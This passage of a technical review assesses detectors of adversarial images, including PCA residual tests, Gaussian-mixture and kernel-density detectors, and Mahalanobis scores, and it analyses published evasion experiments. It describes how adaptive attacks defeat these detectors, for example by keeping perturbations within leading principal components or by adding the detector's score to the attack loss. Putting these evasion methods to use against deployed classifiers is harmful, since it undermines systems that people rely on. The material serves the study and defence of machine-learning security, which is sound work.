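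The proof also requires the size of a perturbation to satisfy the triangle inequality. The L2 and L-infinity norms do, but the size of an adversarial patch doesn't. A patch completely changes a small connected area of the image, as a sticker would. Two small stickers in opposite corners are each within the budget, but one small sticker can't cover both, so the step that adds $\epsilon/2$ to $\epsilon/2$ fails.

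## Tests of PCA detectors on images

Hendrycks and Gimpel published one of the results that failed Tramèr's check. Their detector scores an image by the variance of its late whitened coefficients. They reported that detection was nearly perfect and that an attempt to evade the detector failed. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment in 2017, they traced the MNIST result to the black border around the digits, found no signal on CIFAR-10, and got attacks past the detector.

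### Nearly perfect detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet whose 64-by-64-pixel images each contain 12,288 numbers. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, changed pixels by 10 of the 255 brightness levels. Their iterative attack used a step size a tenth as large and added a mild penalty on the perturbation's L2 norm. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen label, and they kept an image only if the classifier gave that label a probability above 50%.

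| Dataset | Coefficients used | AUROC, one-step attack | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to last | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 700th to last | 100% | 100% |

The one-step attack was very easy to detect. Every image it produced scored more than ten standard deviations from the average for normal images, and on MNIST the gap was more than 10 billion standard deviations. The iterative results are weaker than their AUROCs suggest. If the scores of normal and adversarial images were both Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 92.8% would mean catching only about 40% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

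Their detector based on a neural network's reconstruction had an AUROC of 96.2% on MNIST. The network rebuilt each digit from a layer of ten units, with the classifier's logits as an extra input. They reported no attempt to evade this detector.

They did try to evade the PCA detector. Let $v$ be the variance of an image's late coefficients, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $v$ over normal images. They added two terms to the loss of the iterative attack,

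$$-\log(\mu+\sigma-v)\;-\;\log(v-\mu+\sigma),$$

which grow without limit as $v$ approaches either end of the range from $\mu-\sigma$ to $\mu+\sigma$. With these terms, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digit at all, and it failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They did not try it on Tiny-ImageNet, where they had borrowed attack code that was hard to adapt.

This search had to meet a stricter condition than the detector imposes. The detector rejects only high variances, so the search didn't need a lower limit, and its upper limit of one standard deviation is much tighter than a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. If the variances of normal images are roughly Gaussian, about 32% of those images fall outside the allowed range before they are altered. The logarithms are undefined there, so the search can't start properly from those images, which may account for some of the failures.

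More importantly, the attack failed even though solutions existed. It penalised large perturbations only mildly and set no firm limit on their size, so, as in the MNIST test by Raghuram and colleagues, it could have ended at a genuine image of the target digit. We can therefore infer little from its failure about whether smaller perturbations could also have worked.

Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that future attacks might bypass all their detectors. They suggested combining several detectors so that an attacker would have to make conspicuous changes to evade them all.

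### The black border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner computed the nearest adversarial image they could find for each test digit. They compared the average absolute size of each PCA coordinate in normal and adversarial digits. The averages matched for the leading coordinates, but those for the late coordinates were much larger in the adversarial digits, as in the original paper.

This happened because MNIST's makers centred smaller images of digits on a 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels near the edge are almost always black. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Their coefficients make up most of the 85 that the detector used on MNIST.

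This also explains the gap of 10 billion standard deviations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the variances of all MNIST pixels add up to about 53, so a component with $10^{-30}$ of the total has a standard deviation below $10^{-14}$. A change of one brightness level along it is hundreds of billions of standard deviations. If a pixel is black in every training image, its true variance is zero, and any variance the software computes for it is rounding error.

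In effect, the detector was checking whether the border was still black. An ordinary attack adds faint grey to the border, but dust on a scanner would do the same. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker might avoid detection just by leaving those pixels unchanged. The border is probably also why the earlier attempt at evasion failed, since almost any step that changed it would have pushed the variance far outside the permitted range.

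### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, which have no black border, and concluded that the defence works only on MNIST. This seems to conflict with the reported AUROC of 92.8%, unless the two papers tested different things.

The attacks differed greatly in strength. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 brightness levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.2, about 13 times the average of 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the iterative attack, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an L2 norm of 0.43 in a related CIFAR-10 experiment with the same step size and penalty, which is still two and a half times as large as Carlini and Wagner's. The scaled residual grows with the square of the perturbation's L2 norm, so along the same direction these two attacks would add about 165 and 6.5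 times as much to it as Carlini and Wagner's, making them easier to detect.

The papers also used different measurements and classifiers. One computed a single score for each image and reported how well it separated the two groups. The other compared each component's average size and gave no AUROC for CIFAR-10. The most plausible reading is that the late coefficients do reveal crude attacks on CIFAR-10 and that the signal weakens as perturbations get smaller, but neither paper varied only the perturbation size. Carlini and Wagner did not test Tiny-ImageNet.

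Carlini and Wagner also attacked the detector directly by restricting the perturbation to the first $k$ principal components. This left all later coefficients unchanged, and the detector didn't catch the resulting examples. These examples are stronger evidence about the detector than the earlier failure to find any that evade it.

### Classifying from the leading components

Bhagoji and colleagues explain why attacks on linear classifiers would use the late components. In PCA coordinates, a linear classifier computes $\sum_i w_i y_i$. If normal data have a standard deviation of 3 along the first component and 0.1 along the third, the third needs a weight 30 times as large to influence the result equally. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification is proportional to the weights, so it goes mostly into the third component, where normal data hardly vary.

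They found this pattern in a linear classifier for MNIST, where many low-variance components had large weights. The first component was an exception, with the largest weight because it points along the difference between the class averages.

Training on only the leading components prevents an attacker from exploiting these directions. The defence worked well for the linear classifier against an attacker who knew about it. With 80 of the 784 components, perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5 fooled the classifier on 19.8% of digits instead of 99%, and accuracy on normal digits fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%.

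The gains for neural networks were smaller. With 40 components, the C&W attack needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.16 instead of 1.5 to fool a small network on 90% of digits. For a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal improvement. They suspect that PCA removes local detail that these networks rely on.

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 small networks on MNIST, using between 9 and 784 principal components. The hardest to attack used 25 components and was nearly three times as robust as the one that used all 784. But an ordinary, undefended convolutional network was even harder to fool and also more accurate, classifying 99.5% of normal digits correctly.

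That comparison mixes the effects of PCA and the network's design, so they ran another. They projected each digit onto the leading components, turned the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no harder to fool than a convolutional network trained on the original digits.

On MNIST, keeping perturbations out of the late principal components hardly increased the size needed to fool a convolutional network. An attacker could therefore evade a residual test there without making much larger changes to the image. The test is more useful for defending the linear classifier, which did depend on directions that the test measures.

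### PCA on hidden layers

Li and Li, in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for the same pattern in features. They fitted PCA to a late layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, using 50,000 normal images and 4,000 adversarial ones. Along the first two components, the adversarial images were in the middle of the normal ones. They varied less than normal images over the first 500 to 700 components and more over the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

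A classifier trained on these late components separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Li and Li nevertheless abandoned it because they reasoned that an attacker who knew about the detector could easily erase the traces, since the late components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the pixel detector worked on the same principle.

Li and Li instead adopted a detector that uses the convolutional layers. Each of these layers produces a list of feature values at every position in the image, which they treated as a sample from a distribution. For each image, they computed the mean absolute value of each normalised PCA coefficient and the extremes and quartiles of the features. They trained a linear classifier on these statistics at each layer, using normal and adversarial images, and chained the classifiers into a cascade. Each stage accepts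 the images that look normal and passes the rest to the next stage.

In Li and Li's tests on ImageNet, the cascade was right 90.7% of the time for VGG and 83.4% for AlexNet, an older network. They trained it on adversarial images made with the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, but it also detected a very different kind, meaningless patterns evolved to get a confident label, with an AUROC of 98.2%. Li and Li argued that gradient attacks could not easily evade the cascade because it uses statistics such as quartiles, which are not smooth. They didn't test this by attacking the cascade, and an attacker can often replace such a step with a smooth approximation.

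Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for smaller images and trained it on their own attack. The first stage had a true positive rate of 62% at a false positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Random guessing would give equal true and false positive rates. They didn't need an adaptive attack because the detector already failed against an oblivious one.

They contrast these figures with a true positive rate of 80% and no false positives for the original first stage. Li and Li's figure, however, is for normal images. In their early experiments, the first stage cleared more than 80% of these without clearing any adversarial ones. When Li and Li later tested layers individually, the earliest reached 57.5% accuracy for AlexNet and 72.1% for VGG. With equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, the rates in the rerun correspond to accuracies of 62.5% and 58%, so the first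 stages in the two papers are closer than the contrast suggests.

Carlini and Wagner also describe a different rule for combining the stages. Their cascade rejects an image if any stage rejects it, and they report that it rejected 92% of normal MNIST images and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 images. The original design treats an image as adversarial only if every stage flags it, so each added stage makes false positives rarer. Stages this weak would still perform poorly under the original rule, because five independent stages with the MNIST rates would reject fewer than 1% of normal images but miss 91% of attacks. The rerun is therefore good evidence that the early-layer statistics are weak on small images, but poor evidence about the original cascade's false positive rate on ImageNet.

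Despite the rerun, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still lists the PCA cascade among recent advances in detection.

### Where the perturbations fall

Large late coefficients don't show that attacks are concentrated in the late components, because whitening divides each coefficient by its component's standard deviation. In the three-axis example, where the standard deviations are 3, 2 and 0.1, a perturbation of 0.5 along each axis becomes 0.17, 0.25 and 5 after whitening. A whitened plot would make the perturbation look concentrated along the third axis, although it is equally large along all three.

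Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, separate the two effects. If a perturbation $\delta$ is independent of the image, it can raise the variance along component $i$ from $\lambda_i$ to at most $\lambda_i + \|\delta\|^2$, so the variance grows by a factor of at most

$$1 + \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The smaller the eigenvalue, the larger this factor can be. A perturbation can reach the limit along only one component, because the squared changes along all components add up to $\|\delta\|^2$. A perturbation spread evenly across the 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image would put 1/3,072 of $\|\delta\|^2$ into each.

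On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the fast gradient sign method came much closer to the limit along the last component than random noise did. This is evidence that at least this attack is biased toward that component. In plots by Cheng and colleagues for PGD with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the distributions of normal and adversarial images coincided along the leading components shown but separated clearly along the last ones.

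Their detector keeps only the last 32 components and combines them with a measure of how sharply the classifier's error curves around the input. They fitted it to normal images alone and tested it against eight attacks. Its overall AUROC was 94.9% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on house numbers and 89.7% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their summary of the evaluation covers computing time, sensitivity to settings and transfer between models, but no attack aimed at the detector. An attack that left the last 32 components unchanged would leave the detector with only the curvature measure.

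Jere and colleagues applied PCA to the rows of a single image and measured how much the label depends on the small components. They removed these components one at a time, rebuilding and reclassifying the image after each removal, until the label changed. They then recorded the number of components left and the probability of the original label. A second classifier, trained on these two numbers, distinguished normal from adversarial ImageNet images with 94.8% accuracy on the same attack and network, and 93.4% across other combinations. Each combination had only 100 adversarial images. The attackers knew the network fully but did not try to fool the detector.

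Other studies apply PCA to the attack instead of the data. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) analysed the changes that attacks cause in hidden layers. Depending on the network and the attack, 0.3% to 11.5% of the components accounted for half of the variance in these changes, and 7.6% to 58.3% accounted for 90% of it. Adversarial patches needed the fewest components, and PGD and a similar iterative attack needed the most.

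A classifier's gradients can also share a few directions across many images. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) starts from earlier experiments that collected these gradients and found their leading eigenvectors. The space spanned by these eigenvectors contains successful perturbations, and the top eigenvector alone can fool a range of networks across datasets.

Perturbations can therefore be confined to a few directions without lying in the late principal components of the data. The eigenvectors in these studies describe the attack or the classifier, while a PCA detector is fitted only to the variation in normal images. Whether the two sets of directions overlap depends on the classifier, as it did in the experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues.

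### Detectors since then

In *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) add random noise to the last few PCA coordinates of an image, rebuild the image and check whether its label changes. They repeat this several times and flag the image if any copy gets a new label. The idea is that adversarial images tend to lie just across a decision boundary, so a small change may move them back.

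A second version stops early when the evidence is clear, which saves computation on images very close to a boundary. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that images farther from the boundary need more noisy copies, which suggests a counter-attack using high-confidence adversarial images. They define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier, so this attacker may know nothing about the detector.

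Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, replace principal components with random directions. They compute the average features of each class, project these averages and the image's features into many random subspaces, and find which class average is nearest to the image in each. The detector rejects the image if too few subspaces agree. Its AUROC ranged from 92% to 98%, compared with 30% to 79% for rival methods they adapted to use only normal data.

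Drenkow and colleagues call their test white-box because the attacks had full access to the classifier, and they argue that less knowledge could not help an attacker. But knowing how the detection method works could help. The method relies on a theorem that random projections roughly preserve distances, so if an attacker moves the features close enough to the average of the wrong class, that class should be nearest in almost every subspace. Drenkow and colleagues count the voting rule as a protection because it isn't smooth, but this attack doesn't need the rule's gradient. Their test set contained only standard attacks, which didn't try this.

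More recent work mostly uses PCA as one part of a larger detector. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and uses PCA instead of a simpler minimum, maximum or average. The detector had the best average result on every classifier except one, where it came second. PCA was chosen through a comparison on adversarial images, so the design drew on known attacks. It is unclear how well the detector would work against an attacker who targeted CLIP and the classifier together.

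Kernel PCA is meant to overcome the limits of a flat subspace. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on the vision of self-driving cars, describes a version that passes features through random wave-shaped functions and then applies ordinary PCA to the results. The reconstruction error can then account for curved structure in the data, which ordinary PCA on a network's features often misses. An attacker can still compute the gradient of this error because the wave functions are smooth.

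*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) lists Cheng and colleagues' last-component method among current detectors that need no knowledge of the attack. Its own method uses JPEG2000 compression, which discards fine detail much as PCA discards late components. The paper acknowledges that compression alone is not a complete defence. If a detector scores inputs by what compression removes, an attacker can look for a perturbation that survives compression, just as Carlini and Wagner looked for one within the leading components.

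## Tests of mixture and other density detectors

Most mixture and density detectors score the features in a network's hidden layers, so pixel quirks such as MNIST's black border affect them less than they affect a PCA detector. In published tests, these detectors caught many oblivious attacks, especially on digits. They usually did little better than chance once the attacker included the detector's score in the search, and some of their apparent resistance was due to weak attacks.

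### One mixture for each class

I-defender, a detector by Zheng and Hong, fits a Gaussian mixture for each class to the values in the network's fully connected hidden layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They left out the convolutional layers because the values there depend on position in the image, which makes them harder to model.

In the easiest test, the attacker knew neither the detector nor the classifier. Zheng and Hong applied the fast gradient sign method to one small network and gave the resulting images to a different one. On MNIST, I-defender had an AUROC of 99.3% with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 96.4% with changes of up to 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the figures were 98.5% and 93.0%. The perturbations were large, with an L2 norm of up to 8.4, about four times the average for Carlini and Wagner's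 attack on MNIST.

The test mainly compared I-defender with Defense-GAN, which searches an image generator's output for the closest match to the input and uses the remaining difference as the score, much as PCA uses its residual. Defense-GAN did slightly better than I-defender at 0.3 on MNIST, with 99.9%. At 0.1, it reached 91.4% on MNIST and 77.5% on clothing images, well below I-defender on both.

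In their CIFAR-10 tests, Zheng and Hong let the attacker know the classifier but not the detector. I-defender's results ranged from 74% to 91% over six attacks. These figures are probably accuracies on equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, although the paper labels them AUC. It gives one set for a threshold that keeps 95% of the training images and another for one that keeps 99%, but the area under an ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold. If they are accuracies, the lowest, 74.2% at the 99% threshold, means that I-defender missed about half the adversarial images in that test, assuming that it also accepted 99% of new normal images.

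I-defender's thresholds may not have accepted the intended share of normal images. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across the classifier's boundary, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.7% when the threshold was changed from accepting 95% of normal images to accepting 99%. A more lenient threshold can't catch more attacks, so the gain must come from normal images. To raise accuracy by 3.1 points, I-defender must have accepted at least another 6% of them, although the two thresholds were meant to differ by only 4%. Zheng and Hong set both thresholds on training images, which may explain the gap.

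The same test shows an advantage of fitting only normal data. Another detector, a small network trained to recognise one iterative attack, scored 98.2% on that attack but 49.3% on DeepFool, no better than chance. I-defender was trained on neither attack, and its results varied much less.

### Including the mixture in the attack

Zheng and Hong also trained two networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images, each with its own I-defender, and gave the attacker full access to one of them. The attack maximised

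$$J(x,y) + \alpha\,R(x)\,\max_{c\neq y}\log p(x\mid c),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's error, $p(x \mid c)$ is the density of the input's features under the mixture for class $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. $R(x)$ is 1 as long as the mixtures of all the wrong classes reject the input, and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore pulls the features towards whichever wrong class is closest to accepting them. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for $\alpha = 0.01$.

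| Attack and limit | On the attacked network | On the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, L-infinity 0.013 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| Iterative, L-infinity 0.0085 | 63.2 | 85.5 |
| Iterative, L2 0.47 | 69.2 | 84.7 |
| One step, L-infinity 0.075 | 93.4 | 94.5 |

An AUROC of 59% is poor, and it may still overstate how well the detector resists the attack. $R$ becomes 0 as soon as a wrong class accepts the input, so beyond that point it no longer drives the attack to make the input look more normal. If the altered inputs end up just inside the threshold, the AUROC can be high even though the detector accepts them all. Zheng and Hong don't report how many of the altered images I-defender accepted.

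The attack was also limited to ten steps. Its other weakness was that $R$ becomes 0 when any wrong class accepts the input, while I-defender checks only the class the network predicts. If the network predicts "ship" but the features would pass as a truck, I-defender may reject the image even though $R$ is already 0 and the attack no longer adjusts the image to look normal. The one-step attack could hardly adapt, which explains why it remained so easy to detect.

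### Kernel density on digits and photographs

The detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues resembles I-defender, but it scores the last hidden layer with a kernel density estimate instead of a mixture. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector caught their oblivious attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. A threshold that rejects such an image also rejects the original, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker didn't need to know about the detector to evade it.

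To get past it on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their usual attack,

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big),$$

where KDE is the density estimate and $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial digit, which the detector usually caught, and then altered it further until the penalty reached zero. The attack worked, but the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, and at that size people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit.

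The 86% increase in distortion is far more than the 13% that the same attack needed against a detector that was itself a neural network. Carlini and Wagner think the kernel density estimate in effect classifies a digit by its nearest neighbours, and earlier work had found a very similar method fairly robust on MNIST. Their attack also had a stricter target than necessary. It gave each adversarial digit a higher estimated density than half the training digits, while a detector with a 1% false positive rate would accept almost any density in the normal range. The distortion needed to evade the detector is therefore probably below 3.81.

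### Imitating normal features at every layer

Kaya and colleagues also tried their attack, which matches normal features at every layer, on detectors that check one input at a time. They fitted I-defender and the density detector by Feinman and colleagues to ResNet-50 features from 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 images, then tested both on 500 normal and 500 adversarial images. For each detector, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the adversarial images and measured how many normal images it rejected. A detector that couldn't distinguish the two would reject 95% of the normal images as well. They ran the same test on two other published detectors, one that adds noise to the input and checks how the logits change, and one by Raghuram and colleagues that compares the input with its nearest neighbours at each layer.

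| Detector | False positives, PGD | False positives, Kaya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| I-defender | 34% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| Noise and logits | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours by layer | 83% | 90% |

Even the results in the PGD column would be unacceptable in practice, since I-defender rejected a third of the normal images to catch 95% of the images from an attack that was not designed to evade it. The comparison is slightly uneven, because PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.02 and the new attack by up to 0.03.

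I-defender still detected the new attack somewhat better than chance. Kaya and colleagues also measured the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates below 20%, on a scale where chance is 0.5. I-defender scored 0.77 against PGD and 0.61 against the new attack, while kernel density scored 0.75 and 0.53. If they used the standard form of this measure, a random score would catch 10% of the images on average over that range. I-defender caught 59% for PGD and 30% for the new attack, and kernel density caught 15% for the new attack.

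An older attack copies the features of one normal image. This fools many detectors that judge single inputs, but Kaya and colleagues found that it leaves traces at other layers, because two images can be close at one layer and far apart at another. Their own attack only has to match a population of normal images, so an altered image can resemble different ones at different layers. In one example, they changed a photograph of a candle so that a ResNet-50 labelled it "bow tie". The closest normal image showed oranges at the seventh layer, a lampshade at the twelfth and a bow tie at the seventeenth, so a detector that checks each layer separately would find normal features at all three.

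The imitation is imperfect, and a large enough set of images can reveal the flaws. With 2,000 adversarial images, half for tuning and half for the test itself, Gao and colleagues' two-sample test detected the attack in 78% of trials and raised false alarms in 4%. Tests on single layers detected it in at most 27%. These figures assume that every image in the suspect set is adversarial. An attacker who needs only a few successes would not supply 2,000 images. Making 1,000 of them took only about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.

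### What secrecy buys

I-defender's AUROC stayed at 83% or higher on the network that the attacker couldn't inspect. Zheng and Hong conclude that resistance to such attackers is "sufficient for most application scenarios". An AUROC of 83% is modest support for that conclusion, because if the scores of normal and adversarial images were Gaussian with equal spread, the detector would catch about 17% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

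It also matters whether the inputs fooled the second network, which Zheng and Hong report only for ImageNet. That network labelled 71.0% of normal images correctly, compared with 70.9% under the transferred one-step attack, about 62.6% under the iterative L-infinity attack and about 59.0% under the L2 attack. I-defender's AUROC on the two iterative attacks was 97% and 94%, but most of the images it flagged would not have fooled the second network even without a detector, because they had been computed for another network.

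This secrecy covers the classifier as well as the mixture. Carlini and Wagner tested a case where only the density model is secret. The defender built the kernel density estimate from 95% of the MNIST training images, and the attacker, who knew the classifier, built a separate estimate from the other 5%. The attack succeeded as before, with perturbations of the same size.

Hiding the whole network makes attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended MNIST classifiers on different halves of the data and used one to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 5.1 instead of 2.05. On CIFAR-10, when Kaya and colleagues computed their attack on one ResNet-50 and tried it on another, the share of images that got the target label fell from 97% to 46%. Two-sample tests on the second network's layers detected up to 84% of sets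 of 100 images, compared with 3% on the network the attacker knew. When the target was a VGG network, 24% of the images got the target label.

Operators therefore have reason to keep the classifier's weights secret, but by Kerckhoffs' standard the weights make a poor secret. An operator who suspects a leak has to train a new network, and many systems are built on networks that anyone can download. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that uses secret bits, which the operator can replace without retraining the classifier. The detector rounds every pixel up or down to a neighbouring prime number according to a secret bit, so that 0.38 becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. It then checks whether the rounded image and the network's features have similar neighbours.

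### Lowering the Mahalanobis distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class at several layers and combines these distances. Kaya and colleagues class it as supervised because it uses known adversarial inputs to learn how to combine the distances. Distance-based detectors remain a standard point of comparison, though Kaul and colleagues describe them as "routinely bypassed by adaptive adversaries".

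*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) presents adversarial inputs that are almost the reverse of the usual ones. The attack changes an image so heavily that people can't recognise it, but the classifier still gives it the original, correct label. In a small trial, five people gave fewer than one in ten correct answers for CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of 12 or more in L2 norm. A ResNet-18 labelled all of them correctly, with close to 100% confidence.

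The network's confidence did not indicate a problem with these images, but a Mahalanobis detector, which uses the network's features, flagged all of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD attacks. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by $\lambda$, to the quantity that the attack minimises.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Label kept | Flagged by the detector |
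|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

A tiny weight was enough, and the perturbations stayed the same size. A second detector, fitted to separate images but using the same classifier, also flagged nothing. That agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding about the kernel density estimate. Borji got the same result with both tied and per-class covariances, and when the attack had to evade detectors at two layers at once.

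These inputs are not adversarial in the usual sense, and their success is weak evidence of how hard it is to evade the detector in an ordinary attack. An ordinary attacker has to change the label with a small perturbation, which means moving the features from one class's cluster into another's. Borji's attack set a minimum perturbation size but no maximum, and it only had to move the features back towards their original class. The experiment does show that gradient descent can easily lower the score, and that an unrecognisable image can have features as normal as those of a clear photograph.

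Borji also tested the same detector on a vision transformer instead of the ResNet. It flagged only 43% to 50% of the non-adaptive images, so the perfect score depended on the classifier. Another detector, with a separate covariance for each class and a threshold set on the training images, had a false positive rate of 77% on new normal images. Before Borji checked the threshold, this detector had seemed to resist the adaptive attack.

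### Compressed photographs

A detector can also fail because harmless inputs look more unusual than attacks. In 2018, a reviewer of Zheng and Hong's paper noted that I-defender might reject innocent digits written in an unfamiliar style, and that the paper didn't discuss this. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* reports an actual case of this failure. Its adversarial images were artificial faces, altered by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels to make twelve deepfake detectors classify them as real. Two of the detectors studied afterwards, SigLIP+DINOv2 and ForAda, provided the features for a Mahalanobis score.

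The score barely distinguished the adversarial faces from the rest, with AUROCs of 51.5% and 42.7%, even though the attacker had done nothing to evade it. It did much worse at separating them from real photographs saved as JPEG files. At two compression settings, the AUROC was 2% and 18% with the features of one network, and 1% and 7% with those of the other. So in at least 82% of pairs of a compressed photograph and an adversarial face, the score rated the photograph as more abnormal.

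The team also combined five layers of one network, as in Lee and colleagues' detector. In a test with 100 images in each category, the AUROC was 100% against real, artificial and compressed images. But when the team applied the detector to the competition's 24,404 test images, it detected none of the team's own 1,002 adversarial faces. After five attempts to repair it, it detected at most 4.4% of them.

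The team had refitted the Gaussians on a larger collection that included the test images, but the rule for combining layers was still set for distances on the old scale. The average distance had grown from 224 to 1,514. The study attributes the increase to the broader covariance of the new Gaussians, but a broader covariance alone makes Mahalanobis distances smaller, so the new images must have differed from the old ones in some other way. The distances may still have ranked the images correctly, but the failure shows that a perfect AUROC on a few hundred images guarantees little when the data change.

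### A mixture over three scores

One mixture detector from 2025 uses only three scores per image. The first is a local density, which compares ten chosen hidden features with those of the nearest normal images. The second is Hendrycks and Gimpel's variance of whitened coefficients. The third measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image is blurred or stored with fewer colour levels. The detector models these scores for normal images with an eight-component Gaussian mixture and rejects the most unusual 10%. Its designers report 74% accuracy against adaptive attacks and 96% against classic ones.

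Accuracy here covers normal and adversarial images together. With 90% of normal images accepted and equal numbers of both kinds, 74% accuracy means detecting about 58% of the attacks. The 96% is close to the best case. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 93% with one retrained to help the detector. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy with the ordinary network was 52%, barely above chance.

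The adaptive attack was probably too weak. In three of the tests (digits, STL-10, and CIFAR-10 with a VGG network), the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against its oblivious version. On the VGG network, the accuracy was 90% against the adaptive attack and 80% against the oblivious one. An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it, so a good adaptive attack can't do worse than an oblivious one. The designers suggest that the adaptive attack's margin of confidence may account for such differences, but an attacker would choose whichever version works better.

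The whitening score alone had an accuracy of 79% against the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, even though Carlini and Wagner had already evaded that score in 2017. An attack that misses a known way around one of the three scores is unlikely to have found the best way around all of them. The counting rules also favoured the detector. The attack treated each batch of images as all or nothing, so a partly successful batch could count as a failure. An altered image that the classifier still labelled correctly counted as a success for the defence.

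The same tests included a version of I-defender, which had an accuracy of 47% against the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST. All the detectors based on hidden features used the same small selection of them, so this version was not quite the detector that Zheng and Hong built. The designers used adversarial images to make the selection, keeping the features that reacted most strongly to the fast gradient sign method. A detector tuned this way loses some of the independence from known attacks that makes anomaly detection attractive.

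### Training the features to form clusters

One way to address these failures is to train the classifier so that its features do form Gaussian clusters, as Wan and colleagues do. That should leave fewer regions of feature space where an adversarial input looks normal, and make a low likelihood a more reliable sign of an attack.

Tidier clusters don't help by themselves, because the attacker is trying to land inside one. The difficulty of the attack depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features compared with the gap between clusters. If a network multiplies all its features by ten, the gaps become ten times as wide, but every perturbation also moves the features ten times as far, so the attack is no harder. Training also has to limit the effect of perturbations, which normally means including attacked images in the training data.

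The tests of the three-score detector offer some indirect evidence. They included networks trained with reverse cross-entropy, which encourages a classifier to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels. This tends to arrange the classes more regularly. With a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10, I-defender's accuracy against the fast gradient sign method rose from 63% to 72%. On the same network, its accuracy was 56% against the C&W attack, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 47%.

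Training the network on attacked images helped more in one of Kaya and colleagues' experiments. They ran their imitation attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with the usual limit of 0.03 per pixel. Only 42% of the images fooled it, compared with 97% for the ordinary network, and Gao and colleagues' test caught 37% of sets of 300 images instead of 6%. When they raised the limit to 0.07, 82% of the images succeeded and the test caught 46% of the sets. The attacker had to make larger changes and was detected more often than on the ordinary network, although the test still missed more than half the sets.

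There is less evidence for single images. Borji repeated the Mahalanobis attack on a ResNet-18 that had been trained on attacked images and labelled 45% of images correctly under PGD. Again, a small weight on the distance was enough to evade the detector. But those inputs kept their label, so the attack didn't have to overcome the added robustness from training. None of these experiments combined Gaussian clusters, training on attacked images, and an attack that tries to both change the label and raise the likelihood.
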